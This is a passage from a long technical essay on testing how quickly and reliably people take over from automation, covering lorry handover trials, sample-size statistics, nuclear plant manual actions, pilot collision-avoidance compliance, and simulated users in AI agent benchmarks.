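Westerhuis and colleagues explain that researchers can usually present a critical event to a driver only once, because afterwards the driver expects another. This makes it hard to save money by putting each driver through several handovers. On the German motorway, drivers also became 0.72 seconds faster on average over the three days.

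The later handovers are still useful if the testers report them separately. They can show how quickly drivers learn, or which of two tones works better. Pipkorn and colleagues used each driver more than once to compare long and short periods of automation. They varied the order, but drivers had still already experienced one handover by the time of their second.

A separate group should drive through the same roadworks by hand. If many of them also hit cones, the layout itself may be too hard. The group must be separate because a driver who has already been through the roadworks will know what to expect after the takeover request.

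Repeated failures can also harm the participants. GAMA lists fatigue, loss of confidence and lasting spatial disorientation among the risks for airline pilots. It also warns that a pilot may later use a response learned in the test in an aircraft where it is wrong. Similarly, a lorry driver who has learned to expect a warning before roadworks might wait for one in an ordinary lorry that doesn't give them. The testers should limit the number of events, explain afterwards what was staged, and remind the drivers that their own lorries work differently.

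### What counts as a success?

The manufacturer must decide what counts as success before the trial, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever goes wrong. It should judge the outcome rather than the takeover time. A lorry driver succeeds by entering the open lane and staying in it to the end of the roadworks, without hitting anything or forcing another vehicle to brake hard. The testers exclude a run only if the equipment fails, not because the driver "wasn't really trying".

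The trial's designers must also decide how to score a run in which the driver never responds. The lorry then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and stops by itself. Even if it stops safely, the handover has failed, and counting the run simply as a success would hide how often drivers fail to take over.

Counting failures is harder when a trial has several criteria. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (Forster, Naujoks and Keinath, 2021) suggests judging each criterion separately, so an interface tested on 45 people could pass even if two people failed each criterion. That may be reasonable when the criteria test different parts of a display. With five criteria, however, up to ten people, or 22 per cent of the group, could fail at least one. A lorry driver has to do everything right on the same occasion, so failing any criterion should count as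 a failed handover.

### Simulator, track or road?

Each setting lets the testers expose people to different things without hurting them.

| Setting | What the lorry manufacturer can test there | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop test | Whether the messages are legible and drivers understand them | Nobody is driving |
| Simulator | The full fault in heavy traffic, including collisions | The danger and often the motion are missing |
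| Test track | Real steering and braking around soft cones | Little traffic, and no unprotected road workers |
| Hidden-driver vehicle on a public road | Long drives, wandering attention and routine handovers | The testers cannot stage a dangerous event |

A vehicle with a hidden driver is called a *Wizard of Oz* vehicle, after the man behind the curtain in the story. Researchers use one to test how people respond to automation that does not exist yet. The hidden driver can also step in if the participant gets into trouble, so the test can take place on a public road. In the experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, the participants knew that a safety driver was in the back seat, which may have made them feel safer than they would alone. A hidden driver also can't imitate every way software might fail.

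Even a good simulator may leave out something the operator uses. In NASA's first study, the simulator moved, and pilots took an average of 1.83 seconds to correct a sudden roll caused by another aircraft's wake. A year later, the same simulator no longer had its motion system, and a different group of pilots took 2.88 seconds. Comstock and colleagues attribute the difference to motion, which lets pilots feel the roll as well as see it. But they had not planned the comparison, and the second group also flew with a confederate, so motion may not explain the whole difference.

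The lorry manufacturer can use all four settings in turn: the desktop to fix confusing messages, a moving simulator for the main trial, the track to check that a loaded lorry handles as it did in the simulator, and the road to see what drivers do during long, dull journeys. Drivers may still behave differently in real service.

### How many people?

Suppose that a share *p* of all drivers would fail the handover. The chance that *n* drivers chosen independently all succeed is

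(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a perfect result becomes. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a trial without failures. For three people it is 63 per cent, for five 45 per cent, for 20 about 14 per cent, and for 59 about 5 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trial cannot rule out anything below the bound.

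Aviation certification tests may use too few crews to reveal a high failure rate. GAMA recommends three to five flight crews, with more than three if the design is especially new, complex or integrated with other systems. Even if five crews all succeed, four in ten crews could still fail with the same design.

#### Twenty out of twenty

The car industry has a rule of thumb that 20 successes out of 20 support a *controllability* of 85 per cent, meaning that at least 85 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm by reacting in time. Forster and colleagues, who work at BMW, trace the rule to the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), which first appeared in 2006 and came from RESPONSE 3, a project funded by the European Commission. Its successor for automated driving, L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*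 (2022), describes the earlier code as the product of three projects that ran from 1998 to 2008. Forster and colleagues also credit the statistical approach to ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. That standard was published in 2011, after the code, although the code may have drawn on earlier drafts of it.

The calculation behind the rule is simple. If only 85 per cent of drivers could control the situation, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be

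0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039,

which is below the usual threshold of 5 per cent. In fact, 19 drivers would be enough, at 4.6 per cent. Forster and colleagues suspect that the number 20 comes from a two-sided test, which allows for surprises in both directions. But the usual two-sided test puts 2.5 per cent on each side, and on that basis the rule would require 23 drivers. Perhaps somebody just preferred a round number.

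A trial can aim for a controllability of 85 per cent because controllability is only one of three ratings in ISO 26262. Engineers combine it with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises, so they can accept lower controllability when the harm is minor or the situation rare. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard's definitions presuppose an attentive driver. The same arithmetic applies to drivers who have been looking at a tablet, but testing 20 attentive participants would provide no evidence about them.

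A handover success rate of 85 per cent is too low for the lorry, because roadworks are common and a lorry can do great damage in them. If a thousand of these lorries each met roadworks once a day, a failure rate of 15 per cent would mean 150 failed handovers a day, and a rate of 5 per cent would still mean 50.

#### The price of a failure

A single failure means that the trial needs more people to support the same claim. Forster and colleagues calculated the smallest samples that would do so:

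| Success rate to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A manufacturer should fix the sample size and the permitted number of failures before the trial. If one of 20 drivers hits a cone, Forster and colleagues advise against testing ten more and claiming the result for 30 people with one failure. Suppose the true success rate is exactly 85 per cent, which is inadequate. The first 20 drivers will all succeed in 3.9 per cent of trials. In another 2.7 per cent, exactly one of them will fail and the next ten will all succeed. Testing the extra drivers therefore raises the chance of passing an inadequate design to 6.6 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit.

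A larger trial is also less likely to fail a good design. Suppose that 95 per cent of drivers can manage a particular handover and the test requires 85 per cent. In a trial with 20 participants, all of them must succeed to support that claim, which would happen only 36 per cent of the time. Forster and colleagues recommend 59 participants, because the trial can then support the claim even if four of them fail. The same design would pass this larger trial about 83 per cent of the time, while one with a true success rate of 85 per cent would pass less than 5 per cent of the time.

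The success rate in a sample is also easy to confuse with the rate that the sample supports. Forster and colleagues cite American guidelines on driver distraction that require 21 of 24 participants to pass. That is 88 per cent of the sample, but it supports a success rate of only about 71 per cent among drivers in general.

Westerhuis and colleagues instead base sample size on testing whether an average safety score is above a threshold. Detecting a small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation, takes at least 156 people under conventional settings and up to 397 under stricter ones. Their method makes better use of continuous measurements such as lane position. But a good average handover score can hide a few drivers who hit the barrier, so the lorry manufacturer still needs to count failures. Westerhuis and colleagues also question whether a 5 per cent chance of approving an unsafe system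 is low enough. Reducing it to 1 per cent would raise the minimum for the 85 per cent claim from 19 drivers to 29.

Trials with more than 100 people are expensive but possible. Volvo put 106 employees through its track experiments, and more than 750 people tested vehicles in the L3Pilot project. Forster and colleagues consider trials of this size impossible and suggest expert assessment for higher success rates, but experts may not be a good substitute. Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, compared experts with naive participants in a vehicle simulator and found no advantage for the experts they studied.

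### What five crews can find

Small trials have a good defence, which is that their main purpose is to find faults in the design. For that, one failure can be enough, because the testers can watch the recording, ask the operator what happened and look for the cause. If a problem affects a share *p* of crews, the chance that at least one of *n* crews will have it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A trial with five crews has an 83 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects 30 per cent of crews. For a problem that affects 5 per cent, the chance is only 23 per cent, and raising it to 80 per cent would take 32 crews. Five crews will therefore probably reveal a serious flaw in an alert's layout, but they will usually miss a rare misunderstanding that could still cause accidents across a large fleet. In 2012, two pilots were enough to show Boeing that pilots could respond dangerously slowly to a runaway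 stabiliser.

The lorry manufacturer can therefore begin with five drivers. If two of them silence the lane-departure chime, thinking they have dealt with the takeover request, the engineers combine the two alerts and try again with five new drivers, since the first five now know about the roadworks. Once no more problems appear in the small trials, the manufacturer runs the large one. To support a success rate of 95 per cent, it could test 59 drivers and allow no failures, but a design that worked for 99 per cent of drivers would pass that trial only 55 per cent of the time. With 93 drivers and one permitted failure, its chance of passing would rise to about 76 per cent.

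All these formulas assume that the participants are independent and representative of the users. As with the hockey players' repeated takeovers, 20 drivers who each take over three times don't count as 60. Five two-pilot crews provide five observations, not ten. Drivers from one haulage firm may share a bad habit learned from the same instructor. If a single confederate flies with every participant, that person's hints may affect all the results.

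GAMA sensibly advises including both very new and very experienced pilots, which improves the chance of finding problems that affect only one of those groups. But this also makes the sample less like a random draw from airline pilots, so its failure rate may not match the rate in service. A varied sample also doesn't provide strong evidence about each group within it. If the 93 lorry drivers include five who have just qualified, and all five succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate for new drivers is still 45 per cent.

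## How is the time available compared with the time people need?

A trial with 93 lorry drivers is expensive, so a manufacturer should first calculate whether the handover leaves enough time. Nuclear regulators expect such a calculation before anyone may *credit* a manual action in a plant's safety analysis, which means counting on operators to perform it. Analysts derive the time available from the physics of the reactor and estimate the time required from the operators' tasks. They then add a margin for uncertainty and check the result with real crews.

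The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains much of this method in its guidance on fires. Plants usually protect duplicate safety equipment with fire barriers, or with distance and automatic fire suppression. Some instead ask to rely on operators leaving the control room to do tasks such as opening a valve by hand. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), the NRC's guide for staff who review these requests, calls an action *feasible* if operators can complete it in the time available, and *reliable* if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

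### One time from the plant, another from the task

The NRC measures the available time, *H* in the time condition, from the operators' first cue to the harm that would follow if they did nothing. The time required must therefore include *L*, the time the action takes to work, so *L* moves to the other side of the inequality.

A fire can close a valve or stop a pump at any moment, and the plant's analysts should assume it happens when operators would have the least time to respond, which is not always at the start of an accident. Losing the water that carries heat away from the reactor is generally worse early on. But losing a diesel generator's cooling is worse once the generator is running under load, because it could then fail in three minutes. If it were idle, operators could keep it switched off until the cooling returned.

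To work out the time required, the plant writes down every step. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) gives examples as small as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure or checking that a valve is open. The sequence may use only alarms, controls and displays that would still work during the accident. After a fire alarm, the control-room staff have to locate the fire, find the right procedure and call the people who will act. Those people collect keys, radios and protective clothing, walk to the equipment, operate it, confirm the effect and report back. One of them may have to wait for another to finish.

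Estimates for these steps can come from interviews, mock-ups, software models or panels of experts. The NRC warns that operators are sometimes optimistic about how quickly they can act. GlobalSpec's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) summarises an American Nuclear Society standard that plants can also consult when deciding whether operators may perform a safety action or an automatic system must do it. The NRC considered the standard's 1994 edition too broad for actions during fires and probably too cautious for most of them.

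The comparison can involve a lot of paperwork. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's 98-page evaluation, includes floor plans, photographs of the equipment operators would handle, and an estimate of how fast the smoke detectors respond.

### What a demonstration leaves out

The plant must then show that the estimate is realistic. The NRC asks for a demonstration by at least one established crew, chosen at random. To keep the demonstration from being too easy, the plant should not choose only from the most recently trained crews or gather the tools beforehand. If valve wheels in that part of the plant tend to be stiff, the demonstration should reproduce that.

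Even so, the demonstration takes place without smoke in the corridor, and at a running reactor an operator may only be able to pretend to turn the valve. A real fire could also leave water on the floor, and some operators could cope less well than others with a breathing mask. The plant therefore has to show that there is extra time for whatever the demonstration could not include.

In 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked six experts how much extra time operators should be allowed for a real fire, beyond the time measured in a demonstration. In one case, a fire threatened a cooling-water system, and two operators had to go to separate rooms, disconnect electrical breakers and close a valve while talking to the control room by radio. The experts assumed that this work had taken 24 minutes in a demonstration, and estimated that it would take 28, 30, 33, 34, 35 and 46 minutes in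 a real fire. In a harder case, where the fire had already closed three valves, the demonstrated time was 32 minutes and the estimates ranged from 43 to 60.

The panel agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. Doubling 24 minutes gives 48, which just covers the most pessimistic estimate. The NRC later abandoned the rule it had wanted this factor for, and the published guide presents the factor as an illustration that plants need not follow. The factor has no experimental basis, because a search found no data that the panel could apply directly. The spread in the experts' estimates is another reason for caution, since some expected several times as much delay as others after reading the same description.

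### Testing every crew

The NRC's general guidance on manual actions (2016) lets a plant instead set the margin to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. For a short action, the total may then be much more than double the time the action takes. An operator who needs three minutes to close a valve might lose six by going to the wrong room first.

The NRC requires an evaluation however long the margin is between the time available and the time required. If the margin is less than 30 minutes, reviewers look more closely, and the plant should check its estimate by at least two methods. People who did not make the original estimate should do the first check, so that they notice unwritten assumptions.

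The final check is an *integrated system validation*, a test of the equipment, procedures, training and staff together. At an existing plant, every operating crew performs the action in real time on a simulator that reproduces the control room. The results must meet two criteria:

1. The crews' mean time is no longer than the estimated time required.
2. Each crew's own time, plus the margin, is shorter than the time available.

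Suppose the available time is 20 minutes, the estimate is 10 and the margin is 6. Five crews take 7, 8, 9, 10 and 15 minutes. Their mean of 9.8 minutes meets the first criterion, but the slowest crew fails the second, because 15 minutes plus the margin is 21, which exceeds the 20 available. The plant would have to change its design or its plan for the action. The NRC recommends considering automation if no manual plan succeeds.

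Testing every crew largely avoids having to infer a failure rate from a small sample, because the crews tested are the ones who will be on duty. However, their members will change, and they may do worse on another day. The NRC therefore also expects long-term monitoring to check that changes in training, procedures or equipment do not reduce the crews' ability to act in time.

### A formula for slow responders

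A car manufacturer cannot test every driver, so it needs to estimate how many would respond too late. Nuclear analysts have a formula for this, which the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, developed from timed simulator exercises with control-room crews:

*P*(no response by time *t*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*T*½)/σ)

Here, *t* is the time operators have to respond, *T*½ is their median response time, and ln is the natural logarithm. σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the response times, so it is larger when operators differ more. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If operators have exactly the median time, the logarithm is zero, Φ(0) is one half, and half of them are too late.

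The formula assumes that response times are *lognormal*, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution. A lognormal distribution has a long tail of slow responses, as do the takeover times that Liang and colleagues reviewed.

It also gives a way to examine the panel's factor of two. If σ is 0.4, the share of crews who need more than twice the median time is

1 − Φ(ln 2/0.4) ≈ 4 per cent.

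To bring this below 1 per cent, σ would have to be less than about 0.3. A plant that has timed only one crew also doesn't know the median. With σ at 0.4, there is an 11 per cent chance that a second crew, chosen at random, would take more than twice as long as the first. Differences between crews could therefore use up the whole margin, leaving none for delays caused by smoke or a locked door.

#### An obstacle at 250 metres

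A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres per second. If its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 250 metres ahead, it will arrive there in 6.9 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs

36.1²/(2 × 8) ≈ 82 metres

to stop. The driver must therefore start braking within the first 168 metres, which the car covers in about 4.7 seconds. This is the time budget if the takeover request sounds the moment the sensors detect the obstacle.

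In an experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers were reading when the car made a routine request to take over. Their mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation that Liang and colleagues give as 1.84 seconds. The mean is within the time budget, so a designer who looked only at the average would approve the handover.

If the times are lognormal, the mean and standard deviation determine both parameters:

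σ = √ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) ≈ 0.41

*T*½ = 4.33/√(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) ≈ 3.99 seconds

The share of drivers who have not responded after 4.7 seconds is then

1 − Φ(ln(4.67/3.99)/0.41) ≈ 0.35.

About 35 per cent of drivers miss the deadline, although the mean response time is short enough to meet it. Even a driver who starts to brake only a third of a second too late, after 5 seconds, hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h.

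The same calculation shows how far ahead the sensors would have to detect the obstacle to give more of these drivers enough time.

| Share of drivers who respond in time | Takeover time to allow | Detection distance needed at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 s | 225 m |
| 90% | 6.7 s | 324 m |
| 95% | 7.8 s | 363 m |
| 99% | 10.3 s | 453 m |

If the sensors cannot detect anything beyond 250 metres, the manufacturer could limit the car's speed instead. At about 77 km/h, 99 per cent of these drivers would respond in time.

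#### How far to trust the 35 per cent

The example combines an urgent situation with takeover times from a non-urgent one, which makes the drivers look too slow. Liang and colleagues classify a situation as low urgency if the driver can foresee no collision or has at least 15 seconds, and as high urgency if the driver has 8 seconds or less. Dividing the mean takeover time by 1.6, the low-urgency multiplier in the model by Zhang and colleagues, reduces it to 2.7 seconds. If the relative spread stays the same, about 6 per cent of drivers would then miss the deadline, which is many fewer than before but still far too many for a common situation.

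The 99th percentile of 10.3 seconds is less certain than the 35 per cent share of drivers who miss the 4.7-second deadline, because few experiments include enough people to observe it. Among 100 drivers, only one on average would be slower. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 99th percentile at 8.6 seconds, which would shorten the necessary detection distance by 60 metres. It would also raise the share who miss the deadline to 43 per cent. The lognormal is the better choice for skewed data, but its far tail is still an extrapolation.

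The calculation also assumes full braking from the first deliberate input. If drivers lose another half-second while they press the pedal harder, the share who brake too late rises from 35 to about 46 per cent. But some drivers could steer round the obstacle when it was too late to stop.

So the calculation is more useful for identifying a bad handover than for confirming a good one. Two of its simplifications make the result look worse than it should, another makes it look better, and the result ranges from 6 to 46 per cent. Any figure in that range is enough to show that 250 metres is too short for this car at this speed.

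### Predictions and crews at Halden

The formula describes operators who give the right response but may give it late. It leaves out operators who misunderstand the situation, and nuclear analysts use other methods to estimate how often that happens. The field is called *human reliability analysis* (HRA).

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared such predictions with the performance of real crews. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents in a full-scope control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how the crews would perform. The analysts did not see the crews' results, and the staff who analysed the crews did not see the predictions. The study compared complete methods, so it did not directly test the time-reliability formula.

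One accident began with the loss of the water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. If the crew cannot restore it, they must cool the reactor directly by releasing hot water and pumping in cold, a method called *bleed and feed*. In the study, a crew succeeded if they started bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry. The procedure required them to start when the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12 per cent.

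In the simple version, every crew started in time. In the complex version, two of the three level readings were faulty and would never fall below 12 per cent. Seven of the ten crews with usable data started too late, 4 to 24 minutes after the generators were empty. Only one of the three successful crews recognised the fault. The other two started because reactor pressure was high, which the procedure also listed as a reason to start, but their own earlier actions had raised the pressure.

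The researchers judged that a crew that recognised the need for bleed and feed had enough time to start it. But the crews lacked the cue, because the faulty readings did not drop. A time margin calculated from the simple version would have looked comfortable, and a few more minutes would not have given the crews that cue. The analysis must therefore trace how the fault affects each display, as a good human-in-the-loop trial does.

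All seven late crews started bleed and feed before the reactor core was damaged. Once the generators were dry, the level readings showed only flat lines at different heights, which made the fault easier to recognise. Most of the analysts had expected the first failure to make a second more likely, and their predictions for this later stage were too pessimistic. More time can help a confused crew if it brings new information.

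In another accident, the crews had to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. They took an average of 5 minutes 50 seconds, but one crew took 16 minutes 26 seconds and exceeded the time allowed. This crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a minor pump problem, without mentioning the relief valve that would have solved it, and then another five minutes moving to the right step. Doubling the average would have allowed only 11 minutes 40 seconds.

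The predictions varied widely between methods, although all the teams had the same detailed description of each task. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the spread of results as "close to three digits", which probably means a factor approaching a thousand. Some of the most serious errors were on the hardest tasks, for which several analyses gave failure probabilities that were too low. Some analysts correctly described what would make a task difficult but hardly changed the failure probability. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator cannot treat any one method's estimate as a safe upper limit.

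The Halden results are limited evidence about real plants, because the crews worked with one operator fewer than usual and used screens instead of the conventional panels at their own plants. There were also too few crews to check a predicted failure rate of one in a thousand on the easy tasks. But on some of the hard tasks, half or more of the crews failed, which is strong evidence against any prediction that failure on those tasks would be rare. Predictions can help engineers decide which tasks to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

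### Timing an alert for drone pilots

Engineers can also start by measuring how long people take to respond, then choose when the alert should sound. NASA's work on drones is an example. A drone's pilot sits on the ground and cannot look out of a window for other aircraft, so a *detect-and-avoid* system tracks the traffic and alerts the pilot, who decides how to manoeuvre.

In NASA's simulator studies, pilots flew a drone through traffic from a ground station. The researchers timed the stages of each response, including when the pilot contacted air traffic control, began to enter a new course and sent it to the aircraft. The separate timings matter because a pilot in controlled airspace normally asks the controller before changing course, and a better display can't remove the time that conversation takes.

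These measurements informed the standard for detect-and-avoid systems that RTCA, a US aviation standards body, first published in 2017. The standard aims to keep the drone *well clear* of other aircraft (roughly 4,000 feet apart horizontally or 450 feet vertically, with an allowance for how fast they are closing). A *corrective* alert comes about a minute before the drone would lose that separation, which gives the pilot time to consult the controller before manoeuvring. A *warning* alert comes with roughly half a minute left, and the pilot should manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards.

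Suppose that a slow pilot needs 35 seconds to agree on a new course with the controller and send it, but only 10 seconds to send one without asking. If the drone then needs 15 seconds to turn far enough, the pilot needs one alert at least 50 seconds ahead, to allow time to consult the controller, and a second at least 25 seconds ahead, to allow time to act without asking. A designer who allowed only for the time at the controls would have provided a single alert, too late for the pilot to consult the controller.

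Alerting much earlier would produce more unnecessary alerts, because the other aircraft may turn before it becomes a threat. It would also require a longer-range sensor. At a closing speed of 300 knots, the sensor would have to detect the other aircraft about 1.5 kilometres further away for every additional ten seconds of warning.

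## Can simulators, operator models and simulated users stand in for real operators?

The pilots whose response times shaped the drone alerts sat at a simulated ground station, with no aircraft at risk. To check an alert in many thousands of encounters, engineers have to replace the pilots too, usually with a formula for how a pilot responds. Developers of AI agents often have a language model play the human user. Both substitutes have the same weakness as the simulated button press in the traffic-jam script, because the human response is an assumption. A simulator test still involves a real person, though that person may behave differently on a road.

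### Simulator times and road times

Most of what researchers know about takeover times comes from simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, report that 124 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used simulators, most of them of low or medium fidelity. Of the other five, three took place on roads and two on test tracks. A simulator has *relative validity* if it ranks conditions in the same order as road tests do, and *absolute validity* if it also gives the same times. Relative validity is enough for choosing the better of two warning tones, but setting a time budget in seconds requires absolute validity, which Martens and Zhang say simulators may lack.

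Companies that test automated cars on California's roads must report *disengagements*, in which the automation stops driving and the test driver takes over. Early annual reports had to include how long the driver took, as *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed the data from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, the analysis covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, and conclude that real cars and simulators can give substantially different times.

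The settings may well matter, but the drivers differed at least as much. A test driver is paid to watch an experimental system and expects it to fail, whereas many participants in the experiments were looking at a screen. DEKRA's *many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, a summary of research on the California reports, also reports that drivers started more than 80 per cent of disengagements themselves, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Any time recorded in those cases is not a takeover time, because the driver was not responding to a request.

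The overall mean is also a poor guide to a typical company. If the four manufacturers' means had equal weight, their average could not be below 1.40 seconds, so the figure of 1.14 must give more weight to manufacturers with more cases. The slowest manufacturer can then have supplied at most

(1.14 − 0.83)/(3.10 − 0.83) ≈ 14 per cent

of the takeovers.

Ordinary people in real cars can be slower than the simulator average. Those who answered routine requests on the German motorway took about 5.6 seconds. Response times in real cars have therefore been both shorter and longer than in simulators, depending on who was driving and how urgent the request was, and neither result shows how much of the difference is due to the simulator. A direct validation would compare similar drivers given the same task, request and hazard in a simulator and in a real car. The real-car tests can use a public road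 for routine handovers but must use a test track for urgent ones.

Road reports can also omit what the driver did, noticed and remembered, as when a disengagement report gives only the takeover time. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favarò tested 40 drivers in a simulator that gave an audible and a visual warning when its automation failed. *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* reports that more than three-quarters accelerated and steered instead of braking, and that a third of those believed afterwards that they had braked. Half of the drivers said they had not seen the visual warning.

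### After months of use

An hour-long trial can't show what people do with a system after six months, and even the German motorway study lasted only three days. The California reports cover several years, and DEKRA describes a slight rise in manual disengagements. The researchers suggest that drivers may have lost some confidence in the automation or may have learned its limits through experience. The result is weak evidence about how owners behave, because test drivers are expected to stay suspicious of the system as part of their job.

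The crash records from Tesla's Autopilot come from owners, but they leave out every takeover that went well. To learn how handovers change with long use, a manufacturer would have to log the uneventful ones too, and compare each driver's first month with a later one, such as the twelfth. It would also have to track people who stopped using the system. If the drivers who distrust it switch it off for good, the data from later months will come mostly from drivers who trust it, and trust will seem to grow even if nobody's opinion has changed.

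### The standard pilot

Aviation has much longer records for one type of alert. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, issues a *resolution advisory* telling the pilot to climb or descend. TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot waits five seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. According to Londner and Moss's *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard pilot model assumes the same delay and acceleration.

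These numbers determine how far the aircraft will move. A climb advisory initially asks for 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At 0.25 g, an aircraft in level flight reaches that rate in about 3.1 seconds, during which it climbs 39 feet. Fifteen seconds after the advisory, it has therefore climbed

39 + 25 × (15 − 5 − 3.1) ≈ 210 feet.

If the pilot takes ten seconds to begin instead of five, the aircraft has climbed only about 85 feet by then.

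Real pilots often do not follow the advisory. Londner and Moss cite a study of US radar data in which pilots complied with 41 per cent of climb advisories and 59 per cent of descend advisories. Their own analysis generously counts pilots as complying if they reach 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. That rate is little more than a quarter of what TCAS requires.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also used radar recordings in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a European study for the air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal to pilots and controllers, reports that EUROCONTROL found pilots followed 38 per cent of advisories correctly and flew in the opposite direction in 34 per cent of cases. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a second scoring method produced significantly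 fewer missing or opposite responses, although compliance was still low.

Other kinds of evidence show higher compliance. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found full compliance in 68 per cent of experimental runs. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, summarised in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, the answers implied that pilots had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. These figures are not strictly comparable because the definitions differ, but their order is consistent with pilots complying more when researchers are watching and remembering more compliance than there was.

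The low radar figures do not measure how often pilots fail in emergencies. US pilots may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, or if they believe complying would be dangerous. Londner and Moss also cite an analysis in which 51 per cent of advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

Replacing the standard pilot with one who responds some fixed share of the time can still underestimate the danger. Londner and Moss used tens of thousands of recorded encounters to estimate how the chance of a response varied with the circumstances. When they simulated the same safety-critical encounters once with these varying probabilities and once with their average, the collision risk was lower with the average.

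An invented example shows how this can happen. In half of all encounters, pilots respond 90 per cent of the time, and a missed response leads to a collision in 1 per cent of cases. In the other half, they respond 30 per cent of the time, and a missed response leads to a collision in 5 per cent. A response always prevents the collision. With the average response rate of 60 per cent everywhere, the collision risk is

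0.4 × (0.01 + 0.05)/2 = 1.2 per cent,

but the true risk is

(0.1 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.05)/2 = 1.8 per cent.

The average is too optimistic because pilots respond least in the encounters where a response matters most. The nuclear analysts' formula for slow responders would fail in the same way if a plant applied one median to every kind of fault.

### The careful driver

Car regulators and manufacturers also use driver models, but mainly to judge the automation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the model driver could have avoided the crash, the automated car should avoid it too. The driverless taxi company Waymo has a similar benchmark called NIEON, which models a non-impaired driver whose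 eyes are always on the conflict.

Both models represent an attentive person who is already driving. The UN model's total of 1.15 seconds is close to the mean for California's test drivers. BMW's participants, who had been using a tablet, took 2.10 seconds even with a time budget of only five seconds. An engineer who used the UN model to check a handover would therefore allow the person almost a second too little.

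### A language model as the customer

AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, often need information, a choice or approval from a person. Many benchmarks use a second language model to play that person. In τ-bench, for example, the agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The simulated customer talks to the agent, following written instructions such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A program then checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the expected state.

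Researchers have since run such tests with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) both replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with recruited participants. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had people compare four chatbots, then repeated the experiment with a language model playing each participant.

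| Comparison | People | Result with people | Result with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: 165 airline and retail tasks | 451 | Agent succeeded in 63.6% | Usually higher, up to 77.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues: 18 retail tasks | About 340 in four countries | Agent succeeded in 45.2% with US participants | 50% on average, from the choice of tasks |
| Kirk and colleagues: conversations with four chatbots | 530 from 52 countries | Participants preferred the two chatbots trained on people's preferences | Similar overall ranking, but poor predictions of individual judgements |

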